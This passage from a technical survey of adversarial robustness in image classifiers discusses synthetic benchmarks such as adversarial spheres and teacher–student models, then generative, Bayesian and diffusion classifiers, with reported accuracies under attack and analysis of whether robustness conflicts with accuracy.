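The synthetic images are blurred but still contain much of the information relevant to these tasks. On real faces, networks trained on the symmetric data were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real images. The synthetic tasks are also easier. The Bayes classifier makes almost no errors on them, whereas networks trained and tested on real portraits were between 86% and 98% accurate. If the real classes overlap, making a classifier robust may reduce its accuracy, even though it doesn't in the symmetric simulation.

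Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on five tasks with real CelebA images and on ten pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. As before, the network and the linear machine were fragile, and fooling the radial-basis machine took larger shifts. On CIFAR-10, however, the radial-basis machine was on average 7% less accurate than the network. Without a Bayes classifier for the real images, these tests cannot show whether the network is fragile because of a flaw in its training or because accuracy and robustness conflict in the data. Richardson and Weiss note that real images may contain unequal variances.

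The simulations do not show which version of the data is more like photographs, because the noise level in one and the broad components in the other were design choices.

### Errors near almost every point of a sphere

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) used a source with a much simpler true rule. Each input consists of 500 numbers and lies on one of two spheres centered on the origin, with radius 1 or 1.3. Its class is the sphere it lies on. A rule that classifies inputs by whether their distance from the origin is above or below 1.15 makes no errors, and no shift shorter than 0.15 changes its answer.

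A neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Researchers then searched for errors by moving points only along their own sphere, so that the true class could not change. The nearest error found from a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Typical points were therefore close to errors, even though errors were too rare to appear in 20 million random draws.

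This follows from concentration of measure, which also underlies the limits of Fawzi and colleagues. If a classifier gets a share e of an n-dimensional sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√n.

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit on the distance to the nearest error is 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit.

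On these data, accuracy and robustness improve together. The more accurate networks have their nearest errors further away, and the true rule has no errors on either sphere. The limit therefore does not support the idea that the most accurate model is the least robust.

The restriction to the sphere is essential, however. If the adversary may leave the sphere and the label stays fixed, any budget slightly above 0.15 is enough to make the true rule misclassify every input. An error 0.18 away is then no closer to the input than the true rule's boundary.

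Gilmer and colleagues explain how a nearly perfect classifier can be wrong in so many places by using a network whose boundary has a simple formula. After a rotation of the inputs, it answers "outer sphere" when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1.

The rule makes no errors on the spheres exactly when every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. For a typical point on the inner sphere, each squared input is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient and the mistakes in individual coefficients cancel. An adversary can move the point towards the directions whose coefficients are outside this range, where the mistakes no longer cancel.

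With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range. With one million examples, at least 325 were outside it, although the estimated error rate was no more than about 10⁻¹¹. Gilmer and colleagues also started training from a solution without errors. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps their attack could find errors. Training on the standard loss can thus move a model away from a rule that is already perfectly accurate on the spheres.

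Choosing a robust rule from a finite sample is not trivial even for this source. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that nearest-neighbour classification fails on the outer sphere, because two random points there are typically 1.84 apart, while random points on the inner and outer spheres are only about 1.64 apart. The paper constructs a different feature from the data and obtains a classifier that is nearly perfect even under attack.

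Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the limit explains errors on real images. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and is on average 6.59 away from a random image. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were on average only 1.3 away, much closer than that error rate required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that such limits probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

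### Students that learn from a known teacher

In a teacher–student simulation, a student model learns from labels supplied by a teacher model, so the teacher is the true model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting*, used a small neural network as the teacher for CIFAR-10 images. They compared the student's output on an altered image with the teacher's output on the same image, which makes the teacher robust by definition. This comparison can show which students are fragile, but not how robust the teacher would be if each altered image kept its original label.

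Yang and colleagues prove that if the inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the units of a fully trained two-layer student can match the teacher's within that subspace and differ from them arbitrarily outside it. Tanay and colleagues used this same freedom to make accurate classifiers fragile. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, more information about the true model made the students more robust. Accuracy under attack rose from 23% after 50 passes through the data to 63% after 300 for students that learned from the teacher's full scores, but only from 19% to 26% for students that were given just the teacher's chosen class.

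These percentages may be too high. An attack that used one adversarially trained student's own gradients left its accuracy at 88%, but an attack designed on a separate network reduced it to 47%. Access to the student's gradients should make an attack at least as effective. Unless the shifts designed on the separate network were larger, the attack that used the student's gradients missed many shifts that cause errors.

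*Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher* (2020) also measures the student against the teacher, but only where the teacher is confident, so here too robustness does not conflict with accuracy.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate the weaknesses of the student from those of the true model in an exactly solvable case. The teacher is a linear classifier with weights w0, and the student has weights w. A "consistent" attack, like the attacks in *The Fourth Quadrant*, may use only shifts at right angles to w0, which leave the teacher's score unchanged. Under a Euclidean budget r, such an attack can change the student's answer at x exactly when

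r‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|,

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to w0, which is zero for the true model.

For Gaussian inputs with variance 1, noiseless labels and r = 1, their formula gives the following shares of inputs on which an attack can change the answer. The cosine measures how well w aligns with w0.

| Model | Standard risk | Any shift | Consistent shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model (cosine 1) | 0% | 68% | 0% |
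| Student with cosine 0.99 | 4.5% | 68% | 11% |
| Student with cosine 0.9 | 14.4% | 68% | 34% |

The three models look equally vulnerable if any shift is allowed, but under consistent attacks, vulnerability falls as accuracy improves. Even a small misalignment can matter when inputs have many dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and a budget of 10, about a tenth of the typical input length, consistent attacks against the student with cosine 0.99 succeed on 84% of inputs.

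In simulations with 500 inputs, both kinds of adversarial risk fell as the number of training examples grew, and the risk from consistent attacks fell faster. Vilucchio and colleagues note that, with a finite number of examples per input, even the best possible estimator doesn't recover continuous weights exactly, so some vulnerability to consistent attacks remains. More data helped these linear students and the quadratic network on the spheres, but not the convolutional networks of Richardson and Weiss. This may be because the linear students and the quadratic network have the same form as the true rule, so more data brings them closer to it.

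Vilucchio and colleagues also varied how many features the student could observe. Over the simulated range, adding features lowered the total risk under consistent attacks but slightly increased the share of correct answers that such an attack could overturn. The total risk includes ordinary errors, so these must have fallen by more than the overturned answers rose. The paper's theory predicts that both trends reverse when the number of features is extremely large. A trained two-layer neural network showed the same pattern as the linear students.

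## Generative classifiers trained on real images

Nobody knows the true model of photographs, but researchers can approximate it with a generative classifier, which decides by Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(y)·p(x | y) / p(x).

Here p(y) is the share of cases in class y, and the likelihood p(x | y) measures how probable the input x is under the model of that class. Because p(x) is the same for every class, the classifier picks the class with the largest p(y)·p(x | y).

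### Why researchers expected robustness

An ordinary image classifier may give a confident answer for an image that resembles nothing in the training data. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image. If attacks push images away from the region that natural images occupy, an altered cat should look improbable as a dog, and the attack should fail. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma test this "off-manifold" conjecture in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*

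A generative classifier can be confident about an image that is unlikely under every class, because Bayes' rule only compares the classes with each other. If an image has a log-likelihood of −5,000 as a cat and −5,020 as a dog, the classifier is almost certain of "cat", even if natural pictures of cats score around −3,000. Low likelihood protects the classifier only if it rejects such inputs, and an attacker who knows the rejection rule can look for changes to the image that cause an error but keep the likelihood high.

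Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, designed a classifier that resists small shifts without rejecting anything. They trained one variational autoencoder for each digit. This kind of model draws a few hidden numbers z, turns them into an average image G(z) with a neural network, and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². To classify an image x, the method searches for the z in each class that gives the highest value of

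−‖G(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − (a penalty for improbable z).

The classifier picks, roughly, the digit whose generator can reproduce the image most closely. Suppose the correct class's generator can reproduce the image to within a distance a, and the others only to within d. If the penalties and noise levels are equal, then by the reasoning in Richardson and Weiss's proof for synthetic images, no shift shorter than (d − a)/2 can change the answer.

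### A better fit can be less robust

By Schott and colleagues' bound, a shift of length r can lower the log-likelihood of the correct class by up to

(a·r + r²/2) / σ².

With a = 1, r = 1 and σ = 0.1, that is 150. With σ = 0.05, it is 600. A model that reproduces images more exactly can use a smaller σ, so a better fit tends to make the likelihood steeper. This does no harm if the likelihood steepens by the same factor for all classes and in all directions, but if it steepens in only some directions, the boundary can move much closer to the data.

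The two-input classification example, in which the more informative second input has a standard deviation of only 0.01, shows how large this effect can be. The Euclidean budget is again 0.1. Suppose a generative classifier has every parameter right except the second standard deviation, which it overestimates at first and then gradually learns:

| Assumed standard deviation | Shortfall in log-likelihood | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
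|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.11 | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 13.8% | 22.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.65 | 2.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.01 (true model) | 0 | 0.08% | almost 100% |

The shortfall is the average difference from the true model's log-likelihood. Each improvement in fit makes the classifier more accurate and less robust, because the classifier puts more weight on an input with little variance, as the true coefficients did in regression. A classifier that instead overestimated both standard deviations by the same factor would fit badly but have the same boundary as the true model. How well a model fits therefore does not determine how robust it is.

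An attacker can also target the likelihood itself, using small shifts that make a natural image improbable under the model. To defend against this, Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, train variational autoencoders to maximise a guaranteed lower bound on the log-likelihood under every permitted shift. They compute the bound by passing upper and lower limits for each pixel through the network. Training against larger shifts raises the likelihood under strong attacks but lowers it on unaltered images. As in the robust Gaussian fit of Ilyas and colleagues, the model that best describes the original data is not the one that does best under attack. These attacks need not change the predicted class, though, since a shift can lower the likelihood of all classes together.

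### Tests on handwritten digits

The earliest evidence showed no robustness benefit from modelling the inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can classify digits without a separate classifier on top. Its error rate rose from 0.88% on unaltered MNIST images to 97.5% under an attack that used the model's own gradients and could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A non-generative network had an error rate of 89.4% in the same setting.

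Schott and colleagues obtained much better results with their autoencoders four years later. They also tested versions of the generative classifier and of an ordinary network that round every pixel to black or white. For each image, they counted the most successful of many attacks:

| Model | No attack | Euclidean, r = 1.5 | Maximum norm, r = 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
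| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Generative classifier | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Generative classifier with rounding | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network did best against the maximum-norm attacks it was trained for, but it failed completely when an attacker could change 12 pixels freely. The generative classifier without rounding was far more robust to Euclidean attacks but almost always failed under the maximum norm. These results are compatible because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8.4. Rounding alone explains much of the robustness under the maximum norm, since it raised the ordinary network from 0% to 64%.

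These accuracies may still be too high. The generative classifier tries 8,000 random values of z per class and then refines the best one, so an attacker has no direct gradient to follow. Schott and colleagues estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need only the classifier's final answers, and designed one attack specifically for their classifier. That attack was not the most damaging one. It left 85% of the images correctly classified, compared with 80% for all Euclidean attacks combined. The provable robustness is much lower, with an average guaranteed distance of 0.69, while the median distance of the attacks they found is 2.3. Even this guarantee depends on the search finding the best z.

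Li, Bradshaw and Sharma made a more controlled comparison by building generative and discriminative classifiers from similar neural networks. In the four generative versions, the decision depends on how probable the image is given the label. In the two discriminative versions below, that probability cancels out. The table gives accuracies under the more damaging of two repeated gradient attacks, with budgets in the maximum norm:

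| Classifier | Digits, r = 0.1 | Digits, r = 0.2 | Digits, r = 0.3 | Airplane or frog, r = 0.02 | Airplane or frog, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative (four versions) | 80–87% | 23–38% | 2–8% | 89–92% | 57–72% |
| Discriminative (two versions) | 48–58% | 1–18% | 0–6% | 35% | 0–4% |
| Bayesian neural network | 82% | 7% | 0% | 85% | 19% |

All the classifiers were more than 98% accurate on unaltered digits. The airplane and frog images come from CIFAR-10, and the test used only images that every classifier classified correctly before the attack.

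The generative versions have a clear advantage at small and moderate budgets, but the figures depend on the attack. One version classified 57% of the digits correctly at r = 0.2 under one attack and 27% under the other. The 57% fell to 36% when the first attack accounted for the classifier's random sampling. Li and colleagues also tried attacks that did not use the classifier's gradients, which were less successful. This makes it less likely that misleading gradients explain the advantage, but a better gradient attack might still reduce it.

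### From digits to photographs

These methods had trouble with the full ten-class CIFAR-10 task even without an attack. Schott and colleagues' classifier reached only 54% accuracy in a preliminary test, and two of Li and colleagues' generative classifiers stayed below 50%. Li and colleagues therefore used a standard network with 93.6% accuracy to extract features from each image, and a generative classifier to model those features.

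The best combination was about 90% accurate on unaltered images. At a maximum-norm budget of 0.02, about 5/255, its accuracy was 38%, compared with 0.4% for the original network. But at the much larger budget of 0.2, one attack left 23% of the images correctly classified and another left only 2%, so the first attack failed to find many harmful shifts. The most robust adversarially trained network in Bunzel's comparison is 75% accurate at 8/255, a larger budget than 0.02.

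Rejecting improbable inputs also works less well on photographs. Li and colleagues set their likelihood check to reject 5% of unaltered images, then let the attacker try to evade it. On digits, evading the check weakened the attack, and one generative version's accuracy at r = 0.2 rose from 36% to 45%. On photographs of airplanes and frogs at r = 0.1, the check caught 8% of successful attacks when the attacker tried to evade it, down from 45%, while accuracy rose only from 57% to 58.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot defeat the classifier and the detector together, but their likelihood results support this mainly for digits. A different check, based on predicted class probabilities, still caught almost half of the attacks on the photographs.

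*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) reports an even sharper contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10. It tested flow models, which turn an image into Gaussian numbers through a series of invertible steps and can therefore compute its likelihood exactly. An attack that used only the model's outputs, and tried to evade a detector as well as fool the classifier, never succeeded on MNIST within a Euclidean distance of 1.5. On CIFAR-10 it always succeeded within a distance of 0.13, even though the detector was strict enough to reject 21% of unaltered test images. A gradient attack that also targeted the detector succeeded undetected on only 3% to 6% of the CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the models look robust.

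To explain the difference, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the blends had low likelihoods, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of the pairs. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted every blend for all pairs, and the blends had slightly higher likelihoods on average than the real images. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without entering a region of low likelihood.

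When the digits were placed on photographic backgrounds, the model no longer assigned low probability to the blends, the same result as on CIFAR-10. It still classified 98% of the images with backgrounds correctly, so the digits had not become much harder to recognise, but most of the variation in the images was now unrelated to the class.

### Why likelihood reveals little about the class

A model can fit images well and still capture little about their classes. Fetaya and colleagues measure fit in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at 3.5 bits each it takes about 10,800 bits. Identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Ignoring the class therefore adds about 0.001 bits per pixel value, and training for likelihood alone does little to make a model learn the classes.

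The effect appears in Fetaya and colleagues' results for three training methods:

| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: bits | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Likelihood and classification loss | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Separate hidden numbers for the class | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On both datasets, the model with the best fit is the least accurate classifier. The true model has both the highest expected likelihood and the lowest standard risk, but trained models can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Fetaya and colleagues attacked only the second and third models, so the table does not show whether the better-fitting first model is more or less robust.

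The small contribution of the class to the likelihood also weakens likelihood checks. For a model to be 99.999% sure of one of ten classes, the image's log-likelihood under that class needs to exceed its log-likelihood under each other class by only about 14. Log-likelihoods of whole images run into the thousands and vary by much more than 14 from one image to the next. An image paired with the wrong label therefore rarely has an unusually low likelihood, even if the classifier is confident that the label is wrong.

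### Averaging over many networks

Bayesian neural networks treat the network's weights as uncertain instead of modelling the images. They average the predictions of many networks that are plausible given the training data. Some researchers expected this averaging to cancel the weaknesses of individual networks, or at least to make the prediction uncertain when an input had been altered.

There was already evidence against a simple version of this idea. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the predictions of twelve networks that differed only in the random choices made during training, which helps little if the networks share a weakness. The average still misclassified 91.1% of digits when an attack with r = 0.25 targeted the whole group, and 87.9% when the attack targeted only one member.

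Later papers reported that Bayesian averaging, which weights networks by how plausible they are, provided real robustness. They supported this with a theoretical argument that, with unlimited data, the averaged gradients an attacker would follow vanish on natural inputs. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the code behind several of these claims and found implementation errors. Correcting them eliminated the evidence for robustness.

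They then trained new Bayesian networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, using four methods to approximate the average. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which researchers treat as the standard for accuracy but can run only on fairly small networks. Simple gradient attacks broke the classifiers trained with all four methods. The networks' uncertainty did not reliably reveal the altered images either, even when the attack aimed only to cause a wrong answer. Attacks could also make the networks reject ordinary images as unfamiliar.

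Feng and colleagues point out that some papers attacked averaged predictors incorrectly, which can make the predictors look robust. The attack should increase the loss of the average prediction, but these papers averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, which gives a weaker attack for the usual loss functions.

When the weights are uncertain, averaging over plausible networks is the best way to predict accurately on ordinary inputs, but it does not account for an adversary. If the network can represent the true conditional probabilities and the data determine them, more data brings the average closer to the true model's predictions, which may themselves be fragile.

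### Adversarial training and diffusion models

Researchers can also train a generative classifier directly against attacks. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) used adversarial training to learn a relative density for the images of each class. The resulting classifier performed about as well as an adversarially trained ordinary classifier of similar size on unaltered images and under small shifts, and much better under shifts larger than those used in training. Yin considers the method most suitable for tasks with few classes. Both classifiers had adversarial training, so the comparison does not show that modelling the inputs alone would make a classifier robust.

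Diffusion models model photographs much better than the early autoencoders did. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) uses one as a robust classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its average error for a given label provides a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the image under that label. The classifier adds noise to an image, tries to remove it under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest weighted error.

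The noise could make such a classifier more robust than the true model. If the method leaves out noise levels below some standard deviation τ, even a perfect diffusion model compares the classes as if every image contained noise of that size. This adds τ² to the variance in every direction. In the two-input example, τ = 0.1 raises the second variance from 0.0001 to 0.0101 but the first only from 1 to 1.01. The resulting boundary is the one in the table's second row, with an adversarial risk of 22% instead of almost 100%. The classifier is more robust because it ignores detail that the true model uses, but this also raises its standard risk from 0.08% to 13.8%.

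Random noise also makes a diffusion classifier harder to test. As with Bayesian networks, the attack has to target the average prediction, and each evaluation requires removing noise many times for every label. An attack that uses too few noise samples may miss harmful shifts. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, at the standard budgets, only adversarial training had produced robustness that survived later scrutiny. Methods with mathematical guarantees covered only much smaller shifts.

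### What a trained approximation can reveal about the true model

A generative classifier can come extremely close to the true model and still be far less robust. Fetaya and colleagues prove this with a constructed example, to which we can add numbers. Let each input consist of 1,000 numbers, and let the two classes be equally common:

- Inputs of class 0 lie between distances 1 and 1.1 from the origin, except for one in 100,000, which lies inside distance 1.
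- Inputs of class 1 lie between distances 2 and 3, except for one in 100 million, which lies inside distance 1.

The inputs are spread evenly within each region. The trained model describes class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. This is almost correct, because in 1,000 dimensions less than 10⁻⁴¹ of that ball's volume lies within distance 1 of its center. The KL divergence between the model and the true distribution is below 0.001 in both directions.

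Inside distance 1, an input is actually 1,000 times more likely to belong to class 0 than to class 1, but the trained model gives class 0 almost no probability there and predicts class 1. This causes an error on about one in 200,000 unaltered inputs. But an adversary with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 can move every class 0 input into this region, so the adversarial risk is about 50%. The Bayes classifier, with its boundary in the empty space between 1.1 and 2, makes almost no errors under the same attack. A likelihood check would not detect the attack, because the attack raises the likelihood that the trained model assigns to the input.

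The failures on CIFAR-10 could have a similar cause. Errors in a trained model can also make it more robust than the true model. In the two-input example, the worst-fitting of the four classifiers is the most robust because it is wrong about the second input. The robustness of Schott and colleagues' digit classifier could come partly from assuming equal noise in every direction, which may not hold for real digits.

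*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem the same way Fawzi and colleagues do, by treating a trained generator as the true source of the data. Its generators produce images of a chosen class. On two common image datasets, the resulting limits on robustness to Euclidean shifts are again far above what trained networks achieve. These limits leave open whether the Bayes classifier is nearly that robust or as fragile as the trained networks.
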